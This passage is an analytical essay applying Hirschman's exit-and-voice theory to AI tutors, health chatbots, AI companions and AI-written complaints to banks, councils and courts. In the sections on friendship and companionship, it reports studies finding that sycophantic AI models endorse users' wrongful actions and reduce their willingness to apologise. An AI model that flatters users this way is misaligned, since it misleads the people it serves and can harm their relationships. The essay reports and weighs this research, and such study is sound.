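In health care, 21% of the recent AI users in the West Health survey said they had turned to AI partly because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. These people had something to complain about, and AI gave them an alternative. But 18% said they had been too embarrassed to talk to a person, and this group seems unlikely to have been making formal complaints.

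The people who turn to AI because of cost don't look much like the wealthy, articulate families Hirschman worried about losing. Among recent users earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Some of these poorer patients may have been forceful critics, but Gallup's survey doesn't show how often they had complained. Gallup could find out by asking people who skip visits whether they have ever complained to a provider, and comparing their answers with those of patients who still go.

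### What a teacher, a clinic and a court no longer notice

None of these studies counted complaints to a school, clinic or court before and after people began using AI, so the effect on institutions must be inferred from what their staff normally notice.

Teachers learn a good deal from questions, which pupils find easier to raise than complaints. A pupil who asks why the denominators have to match shows the teacher that the explanation didn't work, without accusing anyone. The question can also reveal a problem that many other pupils share.

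Suppose that 12 of the 30 children in the maths class are confused about common denominators, and each has a 10% chance of asking the teacher. The chance that at least one will ask is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

If six of the 12 ask an AI tutor instead, the chance that the teacher hears about the problem falls to 47%. If nine do, it falls to 27%. In a lecture with 120 confused students, the chance that somebody asks the lecturer would still be 72% even if nine out of ten turned to AI. AI tutors therefore reduce this feedback more in small classes, unless students there are much more willing to ask questions.

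Homework can also stop showing teachers what students don't understand. O'Neill describes a 15-year-old in Pennsylvania who used AI for daily schoolwork and got mostly B's through the year, then failed his algebra final. His teacher may not have known how little he understood until it was too late to help.

When a patient misses an appointment, the clinic's receptionist can see the gap and ring to ask what happened. If a chatbot persuades someone not to book, the clinic has no missed appointment to follow up. Its income won't fall either if it receives a fixed payment for each registered patient.

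Even a clinician who sees a patient regularly may not know that the patient uses a chatbot. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63% of the young people who had used one for mental health advice had told nobody. A clinician who doesn't know may credit a patient's improvement to a treatment that isn't working, or abandon a treatment that is working because the patient got worse after bad advice from the chatbot.

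Health services also learn of unmet need from waiting lists. Patients who talk to a chatbot while they wait are still counted on the list, but those who give up their place and settle for the chatbot are not. The list then gets shorter, and a manager may conclude that the service has improved.

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, objects to colleagues who justify AI therapists by saying there are no people for the jobs. Turkle argues that the money spent on AI could train many mental health professionals and rebuild community spaces. Long waiting lists support her argument, which becomes harder to make if patients turn to AI instead of waiting. Alison Darcy, the founder of the mental health chatbot company Woebot Health, worries more that people will confuse purpose-built mental health tools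 with companion apps and reject tools that could help them.

Courts can learn from people who represent themselves. A clerk who sees twenty people fill in the same box wrongly has good evidence that the form is confusing. A judge who keeps having to explain basic procedure can see that people need more legal help. If litigants use AI, the court can still count how many arrive without a lawyer. But they may fill in the form correctly, so the clerk has less reason to ask for a simpler one, and people who don't use AI will still struggle with the existing form.

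AI may bring some people to court by helping them draft claims, and keep others away. If a chatbot talks a tenant out of a good claim, the court never finds out. There is much less evidence about legal advice than about health. Ibrahim and Zaki included Reddit's legal advice forum among their 26 communities, but we can't learn much about that forum from an average across all 26.

### When AI makes people ask for more

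AI could also make patients more demanding. In the West Health survey, 46% of those who had used AI for health information said it made them feel more confident about talking to a provider or asking questions. That is more than three times the share of recent users who skipped a visit. A patient who has read about the alternatives may be harder to dismiss, and one who finds other options after an appointment may go back to ask why the doctor didn't mention them. But respondents were reporting how they felt, and some may never have raised anything with their doctor.

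Students have also begun to make demands about AI itself, which universities can hear only because the students are still there. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that American undergraduates wanted AI in the curriculum and thought that cheating had made graded take-home work increasingly unfair. In the Chinese survey, 83% thought universities needed rules for AI study tools.

AI might give staff more time to listen. Hlynsson and colleagues report that a therapist in guided online therapy spends about 20 minutes a week on feedback for each patient, which comes to ten hours for 30 patients. If AI drafted the feedback and each draft took five minutes to check, the therapist would save seven and a half hours. The clinic could use that time to talk to patients who weren't improving, or it could give the therapist 120 patients, which would shorten the waiting list but leave only five minutes a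 week for each. One of the researchers, Per Carlbring, hopes the same psychologist could help more patients this way.

A tutor run by the school could even give teachers more information than they used to get from questions in class. If all 12 confused children asked it about common denominators, the teacher could see 12 questions instead of the one or two that would have come up in the lesson. The teacher might then explain the topic again to the whole class, including the children who hadn't asked anyone.

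But people may ask AI because nobody they know is watching. Of the people KFF surveyed who used AI for health, 36% said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Seven of the 17 students Hou and colleagues interviewed mentioned shame or stigma about using AI. Children might stop asking AI questions if they knew their teacher could read them. The school could give teachers a count of questions on each topic, without names, but in a class of thirty a teacher could often guess who had asked.

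## AI companionship and the repair of human relationships

A woman's closest friend has cancelled on her four times since the summer. Voice here means telling her friend that the cancellations hurt, and it works only if the friend listens and does something about it. If a clinic did this, she could write to the manager, and someone might fix the booking system, but a friendship has no manager or budget.

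A friend who keeps cancelling plans may not realise that anything is wrong, and might stop if somebody mentioned it. A school that misses one family's letter about a teacher may hear about that teacher from another family, but in a friendship usually only one person can complain.

### Exit, voice, loyalty and neglect

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues adapted Hirschman's theory to couples in the early 1980s. Rusbult, Verette and colleagues (1991) describe exit as actively destroying the relationship, voice as actively trying to improve it, and loyalty as waiting passively but hopefully for it to get better. They add a fourth response, *neglect*, which is passively letting the relationship get worse.

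| | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| **Active** | Voice: she tells her friend that the cancellations hurt | Exit: she ends the friendship |
| **Passive** | Loyalty: she assumes her friend is having a bad year, and waits | Neglect: she stops ringing and takes days to answer messages |

Loyalty is narrower here than in Hirschman's book, where an attached member might well speak up. Loyalty and neglect both mean staying and saying nothing, so the friend may find it hard to tell them apart. Earlier research had found that voice generally helps a relationship and that exit and neglect generally harm it, but that loyalty doesn't reliably help. Drigotas, Whitney and Rusbult investigated this puzzle in *On the Peculiarities of Loyalty* (1995) by asking dating partners to keep diaries. Part of the explanation might be that loyalty looks like neglect, and a partner can't respond to patience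 they haven't noticed.

An AI companion, meaning a chatbot that someone uses for company, can make it easier to neglect a friendship. A woman whose friendship is fading may get lonely enough to ring her friend one evening and have the argument she has been avoiding. If a chatbot gives her company, or something close to it, every evening, she can put off the call more easily.

When someone turns to an AI companion instead of a friend, the friend immediately loses their company and so has a reason to ask what is wrong. A school has less reason to ask when a family uses an AI tutor, because it keeps its funding. The friend's reason is also weaker if the friend has an AI companion too.

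### Relief over days and weeks

Estimates of how many people use AI for company depend heavily on the question asked. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) estimates that 27% of American adult internet users have significant emotional or social involvement with AI. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. Having tried one is weak evidence that it replaces anybody. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites better evidence, a finding that nearly a third of American teenagers report talking to AI instead of people for "serious conversations".

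In short experiments, talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, according to *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), a research summary published by an app company. The benefit looks weaker over two weeks. *No Better Than a Notebook* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a University of British Columbia experiment with nearly 300 first-term students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with an AI companion designed to be supportive, and others wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became measurably less lonely.

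The journal group matters because people may feel better after two weeks at university whatever they do. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) had no such comparison group. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, making nine groups. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Since everyone used a chatbot, the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

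People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But people chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more. The researchers did assign the topics, and people given personal ones ended slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. The average person used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day, too little to take much time away from friends.

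### Withdrawal over months

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots most intensively by then spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Because the second survey measured chatbot use and time with others at the same moment, companions may have displaced friends, or people may have turned to companions after their friends had drifted away. Nearly two thirds of the original users had dropped out by the second survey, and their well-being at that point is unknown.

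Both explanations may be right. Moen describes another twelve-month study, of more than 2,000 adults, in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness predicted more use.

The best evidence that AI displaces human company is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses, and the researchers checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and didn't spend significantly more or less time working.

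Few of these people used ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. Even a phone call about a recipe gives an aunt a chance to mention that nobody has visited since Easter.

The effect is small, and 42% of the written comments from the two-week group reported little or no change in their social lives. People also knew which group they were in. The researchers paid the two-week group $80 for following the rules and the one-day group less than $6, and 86% of the two-week group finished the study, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Still, the two-week group remained less lonely two weeks after they could use AI again, which would be surprising if they had only been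 enjoying a short break.

### People with few friends and people who replace them

For someone with no close friends, a chatbot offers a kind of company they did not have before. It doesn't replace a friendship or divert complaints that a friend would otherwise have heard. The accountability argument applies to people who have friends and turn to AI instead.

Most young people with AI companions seem to have friends. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) quotes a 404 Media report on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world. About 33% had an AI companion, and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the 7% without such a friendship had a companion, 26% of the sample would have both, which is nearly four fifths of the companion users. These figures don't show whether companion users neglect their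 friends as a result.

Isolated people may have the most to gain from an AI companion, but they may also be the worst off while using one. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes an earlier study by Yutong Zhang's team, in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. People in distress have more to confide, though, so this doesn't show that confiding lowered their well-being. Isolated people could also miss out on human company if feeling a little less lonely keeps them from joining a club or visiting a neighbour.

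### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

The woman might ask a chatbot what to do about her friend, but many chatbots are *sycophantic*, meaning they tend to agree with users and approve of what they have done. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

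Cheng and colleagues then tested the effects of such answers in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds of chat. Afterwards they rated whether they should apologise, do something to put things right, or change something about themselves. Willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower with flattering replies in the imagined disputes, and 10% lower in the real ones.

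These effects may be smaller in ordinary use than the comparison suggests. According to the earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one model in the live chats had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 10% gap is therefore between people the AI supported and people it criticised. Criticism may account for some of the gap by making people more willing to apologise, and the experiment had no group that talked to a neutral model or to nobody. It also measured what people said they should do, rather than whether they did it.

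In one of the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply. Flattery had much the same effect on them as on the other participants. A friend who always takes someone's side could therefore do as much damage as a chatbot, though few friends are available at all hours, as a chatbot is.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal situation with AI and then thought about discussing it with someone they trusted. Compared with those who had used a neutral model, those who had used a flattering one felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough, and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. Both effects were small. But if someone never tells their sister that a friend cancelled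 plans, the sister can't tell them that the friend has just lost her job and that somebody ought to ring her.

In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those using the flattering model rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those using the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. In another experiment, people blamed the other person in a conflict no more after a single flattering conversation than after a neutral one. That is some reason to doubt that the effect Cheng and colleagues found would be as large if the comparison were with a neutral model, though blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise.

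Small effects could still matter because repairing a relationship takes both people. Suppose each of two friends has an 80% chance of making an effort after a quarrel, and the friendship recovers only if both do. If their decisions are independent, the friendship recovers 64% of the time. If flattering AI cuts each friend's chance by a tenth, to 72%, the friendship recovers about 52% of the time. These figures are invented, and the experiment found a 10% fall in ratings, not in the chance of an apology.

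People may still choose the flattering model. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled models, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, often because they felt it understood them best.

### Churches, clubs and families

The accountability argument applies only loosely to a friendship between two people. Neither friend runs a service that others depend on, so if they drift apart, no other users are left with a worse service. A church or a choir is closer to what Hirschman described, because someone runs it and its members can leave or object.

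But premise 2, that withdrawal does the institution little harm, is mostly false here. When people leave a church, the vicar sees empty pews and a smaller collection. A choir that loses two of its three tenors may have to cancel a concert. Churches and choirs therefore have good reason to listen to their members, unless they have a large endowment.

Premise 3 is also uncertain. An AI companion should appeal most to people who go to church or choir mainly for company. It is a weaker substitute for those who care most about the sermon or the singing, so the sharpest critics may be the ones who stay. The trials measured loneliness and time with other people, so they can't show who would leave a club.

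When people leave a church, the remaining members can lose out even if the vicar hears every complaint. They came partly for one another's company, and each departure leaves less of it. A survey won't replace that company, though it could in principle replace the feedback a school loses.

Hirschman's account of accidental lapses fits families better. A teenager can rarely leave home, and most parents would want to know if they had hurt their child. If the teenager tells a chatbot about an argument at dinner and feels better, the parents may never learn what they did.

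People also first practise complaining with friends and family. Hirschman thought voice was an art that people could lose, and someone who has never told a friend that she is upset may find it harder to confront a head teacher. This is a guess, and testing it would take a study lasting years.

### When a relationship should not be repaired

All this assumes that the relationship is worth mending. For someone with an abusive or controlling partner, a greater willingness to apologise may be part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly low-stakes conflicts for their live chats, so their results don't show how flattering AI affects someone in that position.

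A controlling partner often cuts a person off from friends and family. AI may then be the only place where she can describe what happens at home and learn that other people would call it abuse. If she blames herself for everything, a model that supports her could do her more good than one that weighs both points of view. But the model has only her side of the story, and her partner can use the same app to get support for his.

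Being able to leave also strengthens a person's position inside a relationship, as in the exit-voice game, although threatening to leave a violent partner can be dangerous. Leaving requires money, somewhere to sleep and people who will help. AI could make exit more realistic for a woman with a violent partner by helping her find a refuge or understand her legal rights. AI companionship alone works more like the AI tutor in the extended game, because it makes staying easier to bear without giving her anywhere to go. She also can't count on keeping the companion, as users discovered when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model and they protested. If her partner checks her phone, he may also read everything she has told the AI.

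## AI in civic participation: cheap complaints and automated representation

The AI that tutors a child in maths can also help a parent complain to the school. A parent who dreads writing formal letters can type a few rough sentences about the maths teacher and have a polite, well-organised complaint a minute later. If enough people did this, AI could restore some of the feedback that institutions lose when people turn to AI tutors and chatbots instead, though Premise 4 is that it won't make up for the loss.

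### Complaints to US banks and credit bureaus

The best evidence comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US government agency. It forwards complaints to the banks, lenders and credit-reporting companies concerned, and has published many of them along with the companies' responses.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in 687,241 of these complaints AI had written or heavily edited. The method wrongly attributes about 1.5% of text from before ChatGPT to AI. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. It was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates, at 19.9% compared with 17.4%, which is unusual for a new technology. AI may have appealed most to people who find formal letters hard to write.

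Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, looked at whether such complaints succeed. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if a detection program scored it at 99% or more, and by March 2024 about 9.8% met that test. Companies gave some relief, either money or a remedy such as a corrected credit report, in 49.3% of these cases, compared with 39.9% for complaints that people had probably written themselves.

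People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so Shin and colleagues also compared neighbourhoods. AI use was higher where more homes had internet access and where more residents spoke a language other than English. Neither characteristic predicted who got relief before ChatGPT existed. Using these differences, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate could be wrong if something else changed in the same neighbourhoods after 2022, for example if credit repair companies began to advertise there.

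Their experiments don't have that problem. ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional, and 301 people imagined handling a selection of edited and unedited ones. Participants rated themselves about 0.3 points more likely, on a seven-point scale, to compensate the writers of the edited versions. A second group, who had worked in finance, responded similarly. A third experiment used edited complaints that were no longer than the originals, and the effect fell to about 0.17 points.

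Shin and colleagues also found that the people who used AI would have been less likely to get relief without it. Companies had apparently been turning some people down partly because of how they wrote, so AI made the process fairer. But a bank learns little more about its faults from a better-written complaint that contains the same facts. It can also correct one customer's record without finding out why the record was wrong.

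The advantage may not last either, because good prose will count for less once everyone's complaints are well written. The study's data end in March 2024, early in a surge of complaints. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), complaints rose from about 1.7 million in 2023 to 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025.

### What caused the surge

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI can't explain all of the increase. About 88% of the complaints in 2025 concerned credit reports, and the CFPB lists several causes: credit repair firms that use the complaints system in their business, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools that act for individuals, and companies that try to raise people's credit scores by disputing accurate information.

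Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026) found that 59.3% of the complaint texts published for 2025 were identical to at least one other, up from 3.2% in 2015. Exact copies suggest templates more than chatbots, which usually word each letter differently.

Complaining in bulk seems to have worked for at least some people. The three big credit bureaus reported giving non-monetary relief in 2.1 million cases in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Complaints to the CFPB roughly doubled over the same period, so the success rate may have fallen even as more people got what they wanted. Some of them may have wanted a credit bureau to delete the record of a debt they owed.

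### Councils, courts and a go-kart track

British public bodies describe something similar. In November 2026 the Guardian reported on what people called "AI clog", and a summary on the Chinese news site ifeng gives some of the details. An association of local government lawyers said that most complaints were now ten times as long as before, and that the longest ran to about 200 pages. A caseworker for a member of parliament thought AI had played some part in half of the office's emails. Schools and courts were also receiving AI-written complaints and legal challenges. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, though this was only 5% above the previous peak.

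*AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" of comments and complaints at Newport City Council in Wales. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that staff in Rhondda Cynon Taf, also in Wales, had noticed more AI-written complaints about care for adults and children.

Most of this evidence consists of impressions from people who have too much to read. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reports a more systematic search across 12 countries. It started with 2,288 services and kept 84 cases in which an official or a reputable outside source had linked a surge in demand to AI. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 76 of these cases and more numerous in 50. Some German social courts had 55% more cases in 2025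 than in 2024 and largely attributed the increase to AI. Some letters to these courts ran to over 4,000 pages. In US federal courts, people without lawyers have brought a growing share of cases since 2022, and their cases have become longer.

Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused these increases, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT. The cause is also hard to identify at the English housing ombudsman, where complaints rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Sizov (2026) in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*. ChatGPT came out in the same month that a coroner blamed mould in a rented flat for the death of a two-year-old, Awaab Ishak. The case was national news, and many tenants with mould in their homes would have complained without AI.

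*Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) describes a planning dispute in Sydney over a go-kart track that was at risk of losing its lease. The track's operators appealed for help on social media, and supporters using AI sent the council 3,682 submissions, when the previous record was 800. The operators boasted that staff would need 45 days to read all 345,000 words. The submissions averaged only about 94 words each, and someone reading 250 words a minute would finish in 23 hours, though a planner also has to log them and check their claims. The council learned that many people like the go-karts, which it probably knew after the first hundred submissions.

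A chatbot can help people argue about credit records, disability benefits, mould and planning permission, but it can't replace the services involved. A tenant with a broken boiler can't get heat from an AI app, so they still have every reason to complain. A family with an AI tutor has much less reason to complain to the school, however easy the letter is to write. The surges in complaints are therefore good evidence that AI adds voice where people had no exit, but they don't show that it brings back the complaints people stopped making once they had AI substitutes. Some of the AI-written letters to schools may come from families who also use AI tutors, but nobody seems to have counted them.

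### Why each complaint can tell less

In *Drowning in slop*, Freedman (2026) argues that modern states are built around processes that are hard to use, often on purpose, because the difficulty keeps demand down. The difficulty also gave some indication of how serious a complaint was, since a tenant who spent an evening writing to the landlord probably had a serious problem with the home.

Suppose a housing association has 1,000 tenants and botched repairs for 100 of them. Before AI, 40% of those 100 write to complain. So do 2% of the other 900, perhaps about something trivial or not the association's fault. With AI, 80% of the badly served tenants and 20% of the others write, some of the latter encouraged by a chatbot that tends to agree with its users.

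| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from the 100 badly served tenants | 40 | 80 |
| Complaints from the 900 other tenants | 18 | 180 |
| All complaints | 58 | 260 |
| Share from badly served tenants | 69% | 31% |

Badly served tenants used to be 20 times as likely to complain as other tenants, but are now only 4 times as likely. A landlord with enough staff to investigate 58 complaints used to find all 40 of the botched repairs that tenants had reported. The landlord now receives 260 complaints and, by investigating 58 of them at random, can expect to find 18 botched repairs.

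The landlord won't necessarily be worse informed, because 80 badly served tenants have now written instead of 40. With enough staff to investigate every letter, it would find twice as many botched repairs as before. The number of letters can also remain useful even after a single letter has become weak evidence. Suppose the landlord has a second estate of the same size, with 300 badly served tenants. Before AI, the two estates would send 58 and 134 complaints, and with AI they would send 260 and 380. The gap grows from 76 to 120, but chance variation grows too, so the comparison is about as reliable as before.

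That only works if tenants decide for themselves whether to write. If one resident gets 300 neighbours to send AI-written letters about parking, the better estate will look like the worse one. The go-kart track and the credit repair firms are examples of this problem, which printed postcard campaigns also caused long before AI.

### Fees, filters and summaries

Public bodies can deal with a flood of complaints by making it harder to complain. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had done this in 14 of 84 cases. Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese officials blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy. Such measures are quick and usually work. But a fee deters a poor person with a good case more than it deters a credit repair firm that can afford it, so fees could undo the gain in fairness that Shin and colleagues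 found.

The CFPB now requires people who create an account to confirm an email address and a mobile phone number. A new notice also tells them to dispute a credit report with the credit bureau before complaining to the agency. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that the three big bureaus and their trade groups, which had complained of a flood of meritless and robot-generated submissions, influenced the changes. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center (2026) called the notice an apparent "effort to stifle complaints" and said that the law creating the agency does not require people to go to the bureaus first.

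Both sides have a point, and the figures don't settle the dispute. In 2025, companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected the customer of fraud, and a single credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of those returns. That bureau may have attracted far more fraud than the other two, or it may have been readier to call a complaint fraudulent, which is an obvious temptation for any institution that can decide which of its critics are genuine.

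The CFPB has also said that without changes it cannot rely on its complaints to show what is happening to consumers. According to Frank on Fraud, it plans to stop publishing the text of complaints, arguing that they give only the consumer's side. Researchers and journalists would then lose a way to notice problems the agency missed, and Shin and colleagues could not repeat their study on newer complaints.

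Some British bodies have set word limits or made people use a form. These measures seem better suited to the problem than fees, since submissions have become longer and more complex in more of the cases than they have become more numerous. A 500-word limit is little burden to an honest tenant reporting a broken boiler, and it may even help whoever reads the complaint find the problem.

Officials may also stop taking letters seriously. Schmitz and colleagues mention German and Japanese authorities that dismissed consultation responses in batches. Politicians' offices were more trusting in 2020, before most people had heard of language models. For *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 7,000 US state legislators more than 30,000 emails that year, some written by people and the rest by GPT-3, an early language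 model. Legislators answered the AI-written emails less often, but the difference was under two percentage points. Staff who think half their emails involve AI may be less willing to reply, even to constituents who wrote without it.

AI can also help institutions read what they receive. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools to cope, and Wiltshire Council has considered using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. In *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) notes that legislators' offices have often just sorted letters into piles for and against and compared their heights. AI could pick out form letters and draw attention to unusual arguments. For the Frank on Fraud post, an AI model searched more than 17 million complaints for copied text, which would once have taken a team of researchers. A landlord could use the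 same method to find that 80 tenants with no heating all have the same make of boiler.

This may be the strongest objection to premise 4. Institutions have rarely been able to read everything people send them, and if AI lets them do so, they could learn more from a larger, noisier set of complaints than they did from a small one. But this depends on whether anyone acts on the AI's summary. A manager may find a desperate letter harder to forget than the phrase "heating issues (80)". Software that sorts complaints may also favour some ways of writing over others, as participants in the experiments did when they imagined handling complaints. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines this danger in AI decisions about bank complaints.

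In the exit-voice game, making it easier to complain doesn't help someone whose institution neither fears losing them nor wants to fix the fault. Better summaries of complaints don't help that person either, but they do help when the institution wants to know about faults, as with a landlord who wants to know about faulty boilers.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Writing a complaint can affect the person who writes it as well as deliver a message. People who write to the council about the drains find out who is responsible for them. They may also discover that their neighbours have the same trouble, and if nothing happens, they may remember it at the next election. An AI that acts for citizens could preserve all of these effects or none of them.

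Voters who ask a chatbot about candidates still cast their own votes, so they keep the power to punish politicians. The AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 21% of US adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before that autumn's midterm elections. Many of them may have learned more than they would have from a leaflet. But someone who misses the election because a chatbot gave the wrong date loses that power. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of October's answers on how and when to vote were wrong or out of date.

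Chatbots could also weaken the go-betweens who used to answer such questions. A party volunteer who goes door to door tells residents about the candidate and hears their complaints, such as a bus that never comes. If residents ask a chatbot instead, the party may never hear those complaints. The volunteer can also invite residents to a meeting, where they might find others who are angry about the same problem. This argument relies on a guess that residents would otherwise have talked to the volunteer, and many would not have.

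### Surveys without people

An official who wants to know what the public thinks can now ask a language model to answer as a retired nurse in Leeds or a young father in Ohio, and repeat this a thousand times. This costs far less than a survey, and it can help show whether a question is confusing before it is put to real people.

AI is a weak replacement for the people it is meant to represent. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT imitate respondents to a large American political survey. The average answers were close to the real ones, but they varied too little, and they changed with the wording of the instructions and the month in which the researchers asked. Newer models may imitate people better, but their answers still can't reflect that a clinic's booking system began losing appointments last Tuesday unless somebody has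 supplied that information. The lapses Hirschman described are often accidents of this kind, and a model of people's past opinions can't reveal them.

When an official surveys a simulation of the nurse in Leeds, she learns nothing from it and may not know it happened. An ordinary survey rarely introduces her to anyone else either, but she can tell the interviewer that the questions miss the point, or refuse to answer, and the official may have to explain a low response rate. She can still vote against an official for relying on the simulation, but only if she knows about it.

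### Delegates that act for citizens

In *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, Peter Beckett (2026) describes building an AI agent to email requests for European Union documents. The European Commission often ignored requests for months, and appealing against a refusal took still more time.

This looks like a clear gain for voice. Beckett had already made enough requests by hand to know how the system worked and what was wrong with it, and had a website to publish the results on. The agent is most useful to people who, like Beckett, already knew how to complain. It takes over the tedious part, while a determined critic keeps learning and can still embarrass the Commission.

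An agent that complained without being asked would be different. It could notice a missed bin collection, report it, and get the council to send a lorry the next day. This would save the resident trouble, but they might never learn that the bins have been late all summer or that the whole street is affected. If every household had such an agent, the council would receive excellent information, but residents would have no occasion to talk to one another. That may not matter for bins, but it would matter if the council decided to stop answering the agents, because residents would have to start organising from scratch.

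Schneier goes further and imagines an AI that votes for its owner, based on preferences the owner has explained or the AI has inferred. He expects this would greatly increase participation but "further disengage people from the act of understanding politics". An AI delegate might punish broken promises more reliably than a human voter, since it could check every vote a councillor had cast over four years. But a voter who has stopped following politics would be less able to notice the delegate's mistakes, and if millions of people used the same model, their delegates would all make the same mistake in the same election. Politicians would also have good reason to appeal to the delegate instead of the voter.

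### AI in the chair

AI can also help citizens talk to each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on a political question. An AI system drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

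Of all these uses, AI-moderated discussion leaves people with the most to do. They form an opinion, put it into words, read a draft that takes account of people who disagree, and say what is wrong with it. They probably learn something from doing this. Schneier argues for AI moderators because there are too few human ones, so a town might use AI to hold a discussion that it otherwise wouldn't have held.

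People who send their opinions to an AI mediator can agree on a statement without getting to know each other, so they don't necessarily come away any better organised. A residents' meeting may produce a worse statement, but it also tends to leave the group with a chair, a list of phone numbers and a few people willing to see the councillor. If the councillor ignores the AI's statement, somebody has to call the group together again, and its members may not know each other's names.

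## Whether users can hold AI providers to account

Suppose an update makes the AI tutor praise the child's wrong answers, and the parents only find out when a school test goes badly. They can't complain to the governors, as they could about the maths teacher (premise 6), but they can cancel the tutor that night and have another one running by morning.

### How easily people can leave

At the end of February 2026, many people left ChatGPT after its maker, OpenAI, agreed to supply AI for classified US military networks. A rival, Anthropic, had just refused the same deal. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February. That day Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*. One-star reviews of ChatGPT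 also rose by 775%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

It is less clear that this hurt OpenAI. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million supporters, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Even if every supporter had left for good, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.2% of its weekly users.

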